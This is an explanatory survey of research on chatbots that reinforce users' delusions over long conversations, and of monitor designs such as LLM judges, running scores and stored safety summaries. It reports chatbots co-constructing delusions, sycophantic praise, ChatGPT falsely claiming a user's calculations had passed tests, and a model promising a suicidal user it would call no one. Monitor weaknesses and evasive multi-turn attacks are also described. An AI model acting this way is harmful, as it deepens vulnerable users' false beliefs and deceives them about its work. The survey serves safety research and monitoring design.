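A simulated user can respond to what the chatbot writes, though a language model has to play the user. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) used this method in a test called SIM-VAIL. They combined five psychological vulnerabilities, such as mania or depression, with six things a user might want from the chatbot, such as validation of a belief or permission to do something risky. Each of the 30 simulated users talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations of at most ten turns. A judge model scored every reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

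Concern rose as conversations went on, most steeply for users with mania or psychosis. A clustering analysis sorted the conversations into four patterns:

- low risk, with almost no escalation
- gradual escalation over the turns
- early escalation, in which concern appeared just after the first turn and stayed high
- recovery, in which concern rose and then fell

A monitor that raised an alarm after the first bad reply would sometimes interrupt a chatbot that was about to correct itself.

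The rising average is weaker evidence that caution decays. The model playing the user had instructions to plan messages that would draw out a failure, and it ended the conversation once it judged it had succeeded. The worst reply would therefore tend to come last even if the chatbot's caution never changed. SIM-VAIL shows more clearly that persistent users often get what they want within ten turns. Control users who made the same six kinds of request but had no psychological vulnerability drew significantly less concerning replies.

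Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested the effect of a single correction. They replaced the first reply that scored 7 or more in a conversation with a safer version, then let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning, but only by an average of about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale. The difference was still detectable five turns later. Softening the user's message just before the bad reply had a much clearer effect on that reply.

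The paper argues that filters that look at one response largely miss this kind of harm, but its own data suggest a more moderate conclusion. The average of a conversation's turn-by-turn scores correlated at 0.87 with the score a judge gave the whole conversation, so averaging the single-turn scores would have predicted the overall score quite well. Over ten turns, the main weakness of turn-level checks seems to be that nobody combines their results, though that may not be true over five thousand turns.

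In a study over a longer period, Sterna and colleagues sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, in November and December 2025. The messages come from a man who is stressed, isolated and short of sleep. He begins by asking whether companies or governments might be tracking his data, and on day 2 he mentions advertisements that match conversations he had at home. By day 10 he suspects that someone is targeting people like him to alter their thoughts, and by the end he is describing psychotic ideas. Many of the early messages are questions that anyone might ask. Four trained psychology students rated how far each reply had moved from taking the questions at face value to treating them as possible symptoms, which the researchers call clinical framing.

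The four trajectories do not include Claude Opus 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, which recognised the problem early and kept to that view. Those two models have their own row in the table.

| Trajectory | Models | First clinical framing | Days with advice to step away from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature medicalisation and disengagement | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | 28 |
| Recognition without safeguarding | GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking | Days 7 and 14 | 0 |
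| Delayed and unstable recognition | Claude Opus 3, 4 and 4.1; Claude Haiku 3.5; GPT-4o; Gemini 3.1 Pro | Days 21 to 26 | 0 to 9 |
| Co-construction of the delusion | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash; DeepSeek-V3; Claude Sonnet 4 | Never | 0 |
| (None) | Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | Days 5 and 6 | 23 and 24 |

The four models that never framed the man's decline as a clinical problem became more supportive as he got worse and explained less about how the technology works. GPT-5.1 recognised the symptoms but kept presenting itself as his helper. Because the man's fears include AI, Sterna and colleagues consider that role risky even when the chatbot describes his condition accurately.

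Most models in this study became more cautious over time, which seems to contradict DelusionEval, but the two studies varied different things. DelusionEval keeps the final messages the same and lengthens the history before them, whereas the 30-day script makes the messages more alarming. A model that became cautious on day 21 may have been responding to evidence accumulated over three weeks, or to the first message that would have made it cautious even in a new chat. Researchers would need to send that message on its own to find out.

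The study also can't show that Haiku's alarm on day 3 was premature. By then the man had written that thoughts of being watched were keeping him awake, and in this script he does become ill. Many people who lose sleep worrying about their phones don't become ill, so a fair test for false alarms would need a second script about one of them. Each model also went through the script only once, and some of the dates might have been different in a second run.

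### Should the judge see the history?

Researchers who run these tests must decide how much of the conversation the judge should read, as must a company that builds a safeguard. Psychosis-bench, an early test that Yeung and colleagues introduced in September 2025, uses simulated 12-turn scenarios in which a delusion develops. According to Moore and colleagues' summary, many models confirmed delusions in the test. Scenarios of this length let researchers see whether a chatbot resists at turn 3 but gives way at turn 9. However, if the judge reads the whole scenario, the early turns may affect its score for the later ones.

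Two months later, a team at the MIT Media Lab tested four models on simulated users. For *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) generated 2,160 scenarios from 18 reported cases of serious harm, including psychosis and suicide, by varying the user's age, sex, income and circumstances. The models saw the full conversation, but the judge saw only one turn at a time, along with a description of the scenario, so that each verdict would be independent of the others. It rated 37 per cent of the replies as making the user's situation worse and 53 per cent as improving it.

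Judging each reply on its own makes scores easier to compare across the stages of a conversation, because earlier messages can't lower a later reply's score. But a judge without the history can't tell whether a reassurance is the first or the fiftieth, or whether a reply relies on something the chatbot made up the day before. Repetition and reliance on earlier fabrications are the features of a conversation most relevant to gradual belief distortion.

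The scenario description also gave the judge advance information about the user's trouble, which a deployed classifier would lack. A reply such as "trust your instincts" is easy to mark as harmful when the judge has already read that the user has persecutory thoughts about the neighbours. The 37 per cent figure therefore suggests that a short description of the user's situation can partly substitute for a long transcript, but it isn't evidence that the turn alone is enough.

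DelusionEval's judge receives the earlier messages but is instructed to assess the reply itself and use the history only where the meaning is unclear. Because the judge still scores a single reply, even the best test built from real spirals measures how often a model gives bad replies, not whether the user's belief is moving away from the evidence.

### Do better models make monitors unnecessary?

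GPT-5.4 endorsed a delusion in only 1.2 per cent of replies when researchers replayed conversations selected because they had gone wrong, so it is fair to ask why it needs a separate system to watch it. The replay is also a harder test than ordinary use, because GPT-5.4 has to resist a history full of another chatbot's bad replies, whereas in ordinary use the history would consist mostly of its own better ones. Occasional lapses should also do little lasting damage. In Mehta and colleagues' model, the influence of one delusional reply on the chatbot's later replies halves in about two and a half turns, so if lapses came at random once in 80 replies, the effect of each would have faded long before the next.

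Other tests had similar results. In SIM-VAIL, newer models were generally less concerning than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, almost the lowest possible score. Claude models also played the simulated user and the judge, but Sonnet 4.5 still scored well, at 1.9, when GPT-5 played both roles. By training a model to behave this way, a company can prevent many spirals without reading users' conversations for signs of illness.

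However, more recent releases do not show steady improvement. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 performed much like earlier models on user wellbeing, but with some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely addressed these by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives on claude.ai. That protects users of that site, but not necessarily people who use the model through another company's product. According to Anthropic, the later Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent models had. Performance on short and long exchanges can evidently change independently, so a company has to test both. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 performed comparably to Opus 4.8 on wellbeing.

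OpenAI's latest results are more encouraging. Its safety overview reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol in severe cases where the danger emerges from the broader context and not from an explicit request. This is close to the ability that ChatGPT lacked in the spring of 2025. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) also describes updates from May 2026, separate from new models, that help ChatGPT notice subtle or evolving cues. But these results compare one version with another across several kinds of harm, and do not measure how much caution a model loses between its tenth message and its thousandth.

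The objection also depends on which model a person uses. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20 endorsed delusions about fifty times as often as GPT-5.4 did, and someone who finds a careful chatbot cold can easily switch to one of them. A monitor run by OpenAI would not help that person either, so this is a reason for other companies to train their models better or monitor them, not for the most careful company to do more.

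A better argument for monitoring is that the tests leave out how a model that never endorses a delusion can still mislead someone. It can do this by choosing which true facts to mention, as Chandra and colleagues' truthful sycophant does. In the passages that illustrate praise or encouragement, GPT-5.4 offered it in 62 per cent of its replies. In another set, it took up metaphysical themes in 41 per cent of its replies. Most of that may be harmless, but the effect of these behaviours depends on repetition and on what the user already believes, and a low rate of outright endorsement doesn't show that they are safe.

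Further training can also make a model behave worse without the company intending it, as when the April 2025 update made ChatGPT excessively sycophantic. Tests before release can catch some of these regressions, but Common Sense Media (2025), a US non-profit that assesses technology for families, warned after testing chatbots on teenagers' mental health that "strong single-turn performance masks multi-turn failures". Longer tests help, but even DelusionEval adds no more than 400 earlier messages, while the longest conversation in the harmed users' logs had 5,067. At that length, a company can learn how its model behaves only from its users' real conversations.

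## How would a monitor judge a whole conversation?

A monitor for whole conversations has to use hundreds of messages to judge where the user's beliefs are heading, while the conversation is still going on. Engineers can choose from four main designs, which differ in how much of the earlier conversation they keep and in what form.

| Design | Input | What happens at each turn | Cost | Typical failure |
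|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | The full transcript | The judge rereads everything and gives a fresh verdict | Rises with the length of the conversation | Misses subtle problems, or penalises ones the chatbot has corrected |
| Sliding window | The last few turns | The newest turn replaces the oldest | Constant | Slow change looks like no change |
| Running score | A score for the latest reply and the previous total | The monitor shrinks the old total and adds the new score | Almost nothing beyond the classifier | Forgets a slow build-up, or takes a harmless habit for one |
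| Hidden-state model | Cues in the latest message and the previous estimate of the user's state | Bayes' rule revises the estimate | Small, apart from finding the cues | Rests on wrong assumptions about how people change |

### Reading all or part of the transcript

An LLM judge comes closest to assessing whether a conversation has gradually distorted a user's beliefs. An operator can ask it to list the claims the user now treats as established, find where each one first appeared in the conversation, and check whether anything outside the chat supports it.

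The difficulty is the cost of rereading. Reading Allan Brooks's 1.1-million-word conversation once with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, would cost about 20 cents at the price quoted in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026). A judge that reread everything after each of the 5,000 exchanges would read more than 2.7 billion words, at a cost of about $550. Running it every 50 exchanges would cut the cost to about $11 but could delay an alarm by up to three hours at Brooks's pace. By the end, though, the transcript would be too long for many models to read at once.

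Judges also make mistakes. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of stress tests for LLM judges, found that some overlook subtle violations in long transcripts, while others penalize transcripts in which the violation has been corrected. Judges that gave stable yes-or-no safety verdicts were much less reliable when giving graded scores, which a monitor needs to detect a trend.

A judge may also accept the premises of the conversation it reads, as two other chatbots did with excerpts from Brooks's chat. To avoid this, one model could extract the claims and a second could assess them without reading the conversation, much as Gemini assessed Brooks's theory in a new chat.

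A sliding window limits how much text the monitor has to read by discarding old turns. But if a user's confidence climbed evenly from 50 to 99 per cent over 400 turns, it would rise by only about 2.5 percentage points within any window of 20. Each window would look much like the one before. Storing the first window and comparing later ones with it would reveal the change. A sliding window also loses context that makes later messages harmless, such as an opening remark that everything to follow is for a novel.

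### A running score, worked through

A running score replaces the transcript with a single number. If *x*(*t*) is the score that a classifier gives to reply *t*, the total might follow this rule:

*S*(*t*) = 0.9 × *S*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*)

Suppose the total starts at zero, the monitor raises an alarm when it reaches 3, and a separate check on single messages fires at 0.7. If every reply scores 0.4, the single-message check never fires, but the total goes from 0.4 to 0.76 to 1.08, reaches 2.98 at turn 13 and sets off the alarm at turn 14. If every reply scores 0.2, the total levels off just below 2, where the amount that fades each turn matches the amount added, and the alarm never goes off. A single reply scoring 0.8 sets off the single-message check at once, but it adds only 0.8 to the total, and more than half of that fades within seven turns. A company would want both checks because they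 catch different problems.

The factor 0.9 determines how long the monitor remembers. The next table shows the effect of changing it while the alarm stays at 3.

| Decay factor | Turns for a score's effect to halve | Alarm if every reply scores 0.4 | Alarm if every reply scores 0.2 | Steady score that never sets off the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.1 | Never | Never | 0.6 or less |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | Turn 14 | Never | 0.3 or less |
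| 0.95 | 13.5 | Turn 10 | Turn 28 | 0.15 or less |
| 1 (no decay) | Never halves | Turn 8 | Turn 15 | Only 0 |

With a decay factor of 0.8, the monitor would miss a spiral in which every reply scored 0.55, however long it lasted. With 0.95, it would catch a slow spiral at 0.2, but it would also falsely flag a long chat that scored 0.2 because the user was writing a fantasy novel. Without any decay, even replies scoring 0.05 would set off the alarm at turn 60, so almost every long conversation would eventually trigger it. Raising the alarm level helps with some of these cases, but no setting can separate two conversations with the same scores.

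A common refinement is to subtract the score that ordinary conversations get. *SafeDream* (2026), a system for detecting attacks on chatbots, does this with CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), a statistical method from 1954:

*G*(*t*) = max(0, *G*(*t* − 1) + Λ(*t*) − *κ*)

Here Λ(*t*) is the reply's score converted to log-odds, and *κ* is its average in harmless conversations. A run of ordinary replies can bring the total down to zero but no lower, so 500 turns about cooking do not offset later high scores. Scores that stay even slightly above normal keep adding to the total. For example, if ordinary replies score 0.1, each reply that scores 0.2 adds about 0.8.

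The operator still has to decide what counts as normal. A baseline taken from all users will make an excitable person look suspicious. Adapting the baseline to each user avoids this problem, but it will also hide a gradual escalation, because the baseline will shift as the user's messages become more extravagant.

Averaging the scores would be simpler, but an average dilutes a recent rise. A hundred replies at 0.1 followed by twenty at 0.6 average only 0.18, whereas the running score with a factor of 0.9 passes 3 at the fifth of those twenty. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026), which also deals with attacks, recommends adding scores for this reason and notes that the security firm Splunk adds up small anomalies on computer networks in the same way. Averages worked well in Weilnhammer and colleagues' simulated chats, but those lasted ten turns at most, too short for much dilution.

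A total also doesn't show whether a conversation is getting worse or has been equally bad throughout. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (2025) therefore tracks two quantities across the chatbot's replies. The first is how closely the replies' emotional direction matches a pattern learned from harmful dialogues, and the second is how intense the risky features are, whether or not they are changing.

### Why repeated flags are weak evidence

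Someone designing a monitor might treat each flag as independent evidence and multiply the odds of a spiral once for every flag. In the earlier base-rate example, a single flag was ten times as likely in a spiral as elsewhere, and it raised the probability of a spiral to 0.7 per cent. If four flags each multiplied the odds by ten, the probability would be about 87 per cent.

That multiplication is valid only if the flags are independent within each kind of conversation, and they are not. Suppose that after one flag, the next reply is flagged 60 per cent of the time in a spiral and 50 per cent of the time in other conversations. The second, third and fourth flags each multiply the odds of a spiral by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. Together the four flags multiply the odds by about 17, which makes the probability of a spiral 1.2 per cent.

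Flags cluster for several reasons. A topic lasts for many turns, and Mehta and colleagues found that chatbots tend to repeat their own earlier behaviour. The classifier also repeats its errors. If it fails to recognise a text as fiction, it will probably misclassify every chapter.

The running score has this weakness too, since five consecutive replies at 0.8 are enough to set off the alarm. One remedy is to use real conversations to estimate how likely a second flag is after a first, both in spirals and in other conversations. A cruder remedy is to count each run of flags as a single event and look for separate runs on different days or topics. This ignores the length of each run, which may be informative, but it avoids confusing one evening of role-play with a month of decline.

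### Estimating a hidden state

A hidden-state model treats messages as clues to something that the monitor cannot observe. Picano and Niyato (2026), in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, designed one that updates after every message. It assumes that a user is always at one of five stages:

1. using the chatbot as a tool
2. attributing thoughts and feelings to it
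3. adapting their own behaviour to its social role
4. being attached to it in daily life
5. replacing human relationships with it

A language model checks each message for four cues, such as an intimate disclosure or a sign that the chatbot is displacing other people. The monitor keeps a probability for each stage and updates it in two steps. It first calculates how likely the user is to have moved to another stage, given the kind of reply the chatbot last gave, then uses Bayes' rule to adjust for the cues in the new message.

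How much a message should concern a monitor depends on the conversation before it. Suppose users who are attached to a chatbot are three times as likely as others to write that they would rather talk to it than to their sister. If the monitor had put the chance of attachment at 5 per cent based on the earlier messages, this message raises the estimate to 14 per cent. If it had put the chance at 50 per cent, the same message raises the estimate to 75 per cent.

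In the main comparison in Picano and Niyato's simulations, the stage estimated as most probable was wrong in 44 per cent of turns when the estimate used the conversation history, against 66 per cent when it used only the current message. Updating the estimate takes little computing, apart from the language model that finds the cues. But 44 per cent is still a high error rate, especially as the simulated users' moves between stages largely followed the assumptions behind the estimate.

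Better tracking also did not automatically prevent harm. In one set of simulations, 3.3 per cent of users reached the last stage under a filter with memory, compared with 2.7 per cent under a filter that used only the latest message. When the researchers assumed that protective replies were less effective, the figure for the filter with memory rose to 17.8 per cent, while a planner that also estimated the later effects of each reply kept it at 2.7 per cent. The value of memory therefore depends on how well protective replies work on real people, which the researchers assumed rather than measured.

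Data for building such a model are scarce. Picano and Niyato found no public dataset that labels messages by stage, so they had a language model write 1,500 messages. Their stages also describe the user's relationship with the chatbot rather than the user's beliefs. Someone who used a chatbot only to do calculations for a worthless theory could remain at the first stage throughout.

### Monitors built to catch attackers

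Picano and Niyato note that earlier monitors of whole conversations mostly concern attackers, such as a user who splits a forbidden request into innocent-looking questions. The framework that Mishra and colleagues published in July 2026, called Conversational Risk Accumulation, is a detailed example. It tracks three quantities:

- **Drift:** how far the meaning of the conversation has moved from the user's stated purpose at the start.
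- **Accumulated information:** how much the chatbot has disclosed about each person, organisation or place, weighted by sensitivity.
- **Compliance trend:** whether the chatbot's refusals have become less frequent over the last few turns, six by default.

The simplest version combines the three with fixed weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20. A second version feeds them, along with a few other features, into a small neural network that reads the turns in order. Mishra and colleagues tested both on artificial eight-turn conversations, pairing each harmful type with harmless conversations on similar topics. They then reworded the conversations to check whether the monitors had merely memorised phrases.

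In the table, ranking accuracy is the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful conversation above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The last column gives results at a threshold set to catch 90 per cent of harmful conversations.

| Monitor | Ranking accuracy, original wording | Ranking accuracy, reworded | Harmless conversations flagged, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
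| Fixed weights | 0.60 | 0.57 | 72.5% |
| Neural network | 0.99 | 0.83 | 42.5% |
| Neural network trained to ignore the type of attack | 0.92 | 0.92 | 17.5% |
| LLM judge reading the full transcript | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |

The judge's perfect score suggests that these conversations were easy for a model that could read them whole. The network did poorly on attack types missing from its training data. Its ranking accuracy on a missing type averaged 0.38 after training on two other types, which is worse than guessing, and 0.63 after training on four.

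The results were also very sensitive to the threshold. In a larger test, the third monitor flagged all of a set of ordinary shared chats at a threshold of 0.476 and none at 0.492. Mishra and colleagues recommend 0.492 and report that it caught all the harmful test conversations. But they report a catch rate of only 90 per cent at 0.476, which can't be right if both figures cover the same conversations, because a lower threshold would catch at least as many.

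They also measure "time-to-detect", or how early the alarm comes, but they define it in one place as the number of turns left before the attack begins and in another as the number left before the conversation ends. Under the second definition, the network's average of 1.83 turns means the alarm comes at about turn 6 of 8, when the attack may already be well under way.

Belief distortion differs from an attack, so much of this design is unsuitable for detecting it. The user is not trying to extract anything, so the amount of sensitive information disclosed is mostly irrelevant. Refusals cannot become rarer if the chatbot never refused, as in most of Brooks's conversation. Drift is more relevant, since Brooks went from pi to levitation, but harmless conversations also change subject. In a comparison of three-turn conversations, the fixed-weight score ranked ordinary chats above attacks more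 than 90 per cent of the time, because the ordinary chats covered more varied subjects.

There is also no clear point at which a distorted belief becomes a violation, so nobody can label the turn from which to measure time-to-detect. The same conversation may harm one person and merely entertain another. Monitoring is easier in one respect because the user is not an adversary. Someone who is not hiding anything may say how sure they are or, like Brooks, keep asking for reality checks.

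Training data can also introduce errors. In one dataset that Mishra and colleagues examined, every gradual attack had three turns and every other conversation had one, so a program that only counted turns would have scored perfectly. A monitor trained on known spirals and ordinary chats could likewise learn to judge by length, since many of the known spirals are very long.

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to the problem by studying AI companions. Its test has 1,300 settings, each with a simulated user, a companion character and a situation. The researchers ran every setting separately at 1, 3, 5 and 7 turns on ten models. The average share of unsafe conversations rose from 9.8 per cent at one turn to 19.7 per cent at three, 25.1 per cent at five and 28.1 per cent at seven. Only 16.4 per cent of the unsafe seven-turn conversations became unsafe in the first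 reply.

However, longer conversations gave the models more chances to fail, and the simulated users had instructions to push for a failure. Even if every turn had carried the same independent 9.8 per cent risk, about 51 per cent of the seven-turn conversations would have become unsafe. The results show that a one-turn test misses many failures, but not that the models became less careful as conversations went on.

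Liao and colleagues then used the failures to train a detector, CompanionGuard. It identified the type of harm better than existing safety classifiers, with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 68 out of 100, against 37 for the best of the others. Its F1 score for telling safe from unsafe was 77 on its own test data, but fell to 42 and 59 on two sets of real companion chats.

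CompanionGuard reads the earlier dialogue but judges only the latest reply, so it is a turn-level policy with access to context. Its training depends on finding the first bad reply in each failed conversation. The conversation through that reply becomes an unsafe example, and the conversation through the previous reply becomes a safe one. This works for an insult or a threat, but for a belief that grows gradually, it would train the detector to classify the build-up as safe. None of the 13 harm categories covers strengthening a user's false belief, although one covers false information, including a chatbot's claims to be sentient.

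### What text cannot show about a person

Even a monitor designed for belief distortion would have to infer a state of mind from writing. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint from King's College London, supports judging whole dialogues but argues that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. Two people might both write that they finally understand how everything fits together, when only one of them is still typing at four in the morning and has stopped answering the phone. Psychiatrists face the same problem, because some of their patients at highest risk say very little, and some whose speech is disorganised and far from reality pose no danger to anyone.

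Morrin proposes checking scores against what happens to people. After a short conversation, participants would report how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue. Researchers would then track their sleep and behaviour. For rarer and more serious harm, clinicians would report suspected cases, and patients could agree to donate their transcripts and have them linked to their health records.

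Without such checks, a monitor's measured accuracy may only show that it agrees with other readers of the same text. The judge that labelled CompanionGuard's training data agreed almost perfectly with human raters (kappa = 0.95), but the users in those conversations were language models, so the data can't show effects on people's sleep or beliefs. Nobody yet knows whether a running score of 3 predicts that a person's certainty will rise over the following week, or that they will stay up all night.

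Companies already have one crude measure of behaviour, the time of each message. Brooks's 14 hours a day would have stood out without anyone reading his messages. But a programmer's hours before a deadline would also stand out, so timing could support a judgement about the text but not replace it.

### Novelists, believers, researchers and role-players

False alarms are most likely when a legitimate conversation resembles a spiral. A novelist may spend months with a chatbot developing a prophet's revelations, and the replies may contain hundreds of grand claims. A judge with the full transcript can find the message that explained the project. By then, a sliding window no longer includes that message, and a running score doesn't record what it said.

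Exempting all conversations that begin as fiction would be a mistake, though. Mehta and colleagues report that some of the harmed users' conversations appeared to start as role-play or fiction and gradually turned into real belief. A more useful sign is whether the claims start to affect the user's life outside the story. If a prophet in the story predicts a flood, for example, a user who has come to believe the prophet may give up their flat, while a novelist would go on to the next chapter. The sign is imperfect because people do not tell a chatbot everything they do.

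A monitor may also mistake religious belief for delusion. Mehta and colleagues define delusions to include ideas that are highly implausible "relative to shared reality", and they warn that their labelling may misclassify religious and culturally grounded statements. Psychiatrists do not normally treat a belief as delusional if it is ordinary in the person's community, but a single message may not show what that community is. A monitor could give more weight to how a user's beliefs change than to what they are. It would then be more likely to flag someone who concludes over two weeks that they alone receive divine messages through the chatbot than a lifelong believer who discusses miracles. Sincere conversions also involve rapid change, so the monitor would still flag some people who are well.

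When the user is a researcher, the monitor has to judge how they handle an idea, because a new theory may sound strange and still be right. A physicist pursuing an unlikely hypothesis might show the same excitement as Brooks and get the same praise. The difference is whether the idea actually undergoes tests it could fail, such as having other software or a sceptical colleague check a calculation. Brooks sought such tests too, but ChatGPT falsely reported that its programs had passed them. So a monitor would need to check where the supposed confirmation came from, not just count how often the user asked for it.

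Role-players may write passionate messages to a character without believing that anyone is there. Mishra and colleagues' artificial conversations include a similar problem, in which some users set up a persona to extract harmful content and others set up the same persona for creative writing. The fixed-weight score usually ranked the harmless users as riskier, while the neural network ranked them correctly about 86 per cent of the time. Some monitors can apparently learn to tell these users apart, at least in conversations generated from templates.

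Pairing harmful conversations with similar harmless ones would also suit belief distortion. Moore and colleagues' DelusionEval could supply the harmful conversations. A fair test would add long conversations from novelists, believers, researchers and role-players who came to no harm, to measure false alarms.

Until someone runs such a test, the known error rates are a reason for caution. In the logs of people who had experienced spirals, when Mehta and colleagues' labelling model marked a user's message as endorsing a delusion, human raters agreed only 67 per cent of the time. Real cases are much rarer among ordinary users, so a larger share of those labels would be wrong. Mehta and colleagues state that their system is not suitable for diagnosis, population screening or automatic enforcement.

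## Can summaries and stored notes carry warning signs forward?

Rereading a whole conversation at every turn soon takes a lot of computation, and it misses anything the user said in another chat. Allan Brooks's transcripts are longer than the seven Harry Potter books combined, according to Adler. Other spirals span many chats, as some of the harmed users' logs studied by Moore and colleagues show. A short note that a model updates after every turn and carries into the next conversation could help with both problems.

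Brooks and ChatGPT wrote about 220 words per exchange, so a monitor that read only the latest exchange and a 300-word note would read about 2.6 million words over 5,000 exchanges. With GPT-4o mini this would cost about 50 cents, compared with about $550 for a judge that reread the whole conversation after each exchange. But the monitor's only record of earlier exchanges would be the note, so anything the note omitted or misstated would be lost.

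### Free text or fixed fields

Suppose a retired surveyor spends nine days and 310 turns talking to a chatbot about earthquakes. A free-text summary, in which the model chooses what to write, might read like this:

> The user has developed a method for predicting earthquakes from tide tables. It has matched three past earthquakes. He is frustrated that seismologists have not replied and wants help with an urgent warning to the town council.

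Structured state is a record with fixed fields, which the model fills in and updates. For the same conversation, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Belief | Tide tables predict earthquakes |
| Stated certainty | Turn 12: "just a hunch". Turn 140: "fairly sure". Turn 310: "no doubt left" |
| Support | Three matches, all calculated by the chatbot; no outside check |
| Response to counter-evidence | Turn 95: accepted that a missed earthquake was a problem. Turn 260: said the agency must have altered its data |
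| Isolation | Turn 280: stopped discussing the idea with his sister, who had doubts |
| Plans to act | Turn 310: will warn the town council on Friday |

Nothing in the summary is plainly false, but a model that read it at the start of a new chat would have little reason to doubt the method. The structured record keeps the old entries next to the new ones, so it shows that the surveyor became more certain without outside support and now explains away the kind of evidence he once accepted. The turn numbers also let a reviewer check each entry against the transcript.

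Fixed fields have drawbacks too. The designers have to decide in advance which signs matter. The record above, for example, has nowhere to note that the surveyor has stopped taking his heart medication, which a free-text summary might have mentioned. The language model that fills in the fields can also get them wrong. People rarely give their certainty as a number, so quoting their words is safer than asking the model for a percentage.

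Structured state can be as small as a single number. In one experiment, *AI Psychosis* gave the chatbot a delusion score for the user's latest post and told it to respond "accordingly". Like a running score, this requires few resources, but it doesn't identify the problematic belief or specify what to do about it.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

On 14 May 2026, OpenAI described the best-known system of this kind in a consumer chatbot. In rare cases where context from earlier conversations may bear on a serious risk, a model trained for safety reasoning writes safety summaries. OpenAI keeps them for a limited, unspecified time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. ChatGPT might then calm the situation, withhold dangerous details or suggest a safer alternative. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a summary, how much earlier context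 might matter and how long the model should take it into account.

For example, a user might say in one chat that they want to hurt a colleague, then ask about the colleague's neighbourhood in another. The second chat would look harmless without a note about the first.

OpenAI announced the notes together with new training that helps ChatGPT recognise danger building up within a conversation. It tested the changes on difficult simulated cases and reported these improvements in the rate of safe responses:

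| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so the size of these improvements is hard to judge. A 50 per cent improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 20 to 30 per cent, which would leave most responses unsafe, or from 60 to 90 per cent, which would remove three-quarters of the failures. OpenAI also does not separate the effect of the notes from that of the training. The notes probably contributed little to the results within one conversation, since their purpose is to bring in context from other chats.

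In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality score matters more because later replies depend on the notes being right. An average of 4.34 could mean that most notes contain a small inaccuracy, or that five in six are perfect and the sixth gets the lowest possible score. Neither average covers cases in which the model should have written a note but didn't. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes, so the notes do not seem to make everyday conversations worse.

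The work covered suicide, self-harm and harm to others. It did not cover delusions, although OpenAI had already trained ChatGPT to respond better to psychosis and mania in October 2025. In May, OpenAI named only biology and cybersecurity as possible extensions, and it does not appear to have extended the notes to delusions by early December 2026.

Such an extension would be difficult. A gradual spiral may contain no single message that prompts the system to write a note, so the system could miss it just as a turn-level classifier could. The content of the note is also harder to get right. "The user said on Monday that he wanted to die" is a useful warning and needs no interpretation. "The user says he has found a way to break encryption" may be just as accurate, but it is a useful warning only if the note adds that nobody has confirmed the claim, which requires a person or model to judge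 the evidence.

### What happened when models summarised before replying

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, June 2026) tested how summaries affect chatbots' replies to simulated users with delusions. The researchers generated 4,200 conversations, basing 30 characters on 40 reported cases of chatbot-reinforced delusion. The characters' delusions concerned a relationship with the chatbot, the chatbot's sentience or a spiritual mission. In each 16-turn conversation, the user began without distress, became mildly and then moderately distressed, and hinted at self-harm, suicide or violence in the last four turns.

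Every delusional conversation had a matched control, in which the same character went through the same stages of distress without the delusion. This let the researchers separate the effect of the delusion from the effect of the distress. They tested six models: GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 30B and OLMo 3 7B.

With no special instructions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed or went along with the delusion in fewer than 5 per cent of turns. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 41 per cent, and the three smaller models in 53 to 61 per cent. Delusions also made the weaker models less likely to recommend help. In the last four turns, OLMo advised seeking professional or social support in 37.2 per cent of replies to users without delusions and 8.3 per cent of replies to users with them.

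The models recognised the distress. When the researchers asked them to assess it before replying, they gave it the highest available rating in at least 88 per cent of final turns, with or without a delusion. But recognising distress did not ensure a safe reply. In one control conversation, Qwen noted that a widow who had stopped taking her blood pressure medication intended to die. It then promised her it wouldn't call anyone and praised her courage.

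Aquilina and colleagues then compared eight conditions on the four open-weight models. They left out GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which already had close to the best possible scores. In six conditions, the model wrote an assessment, summary, or similar text before each reply, and the researchers added this text to its instructions. The table gives the average results. The last two columns show how often the replies in the final four turns advised the user to seek help.

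| Condition | Delusion confirmed (0 to 2) | Harm enabled (0 to 2) | Advised help, delusion | Advised help, no delusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special step | 0.88 | 0.49 | 36% | 47% |
| Summarise the conversation | 0.94 | 0.57 | 28% | 41% |
| Write guidance on how to reply | 0.88 | 0.50 | 34% | 46% |
| Assess distress | 0.83 | 0.45 | 38% | 58% |
| Assess distress and write guidance | 0.75 | 0.39 | 43% | 58% |
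| Follow a fixed safety instruction | 0.75 | 0.40 | 40% | 53% |
| Assess delusion | 0.66 | 0.38 | 39% | 47% |
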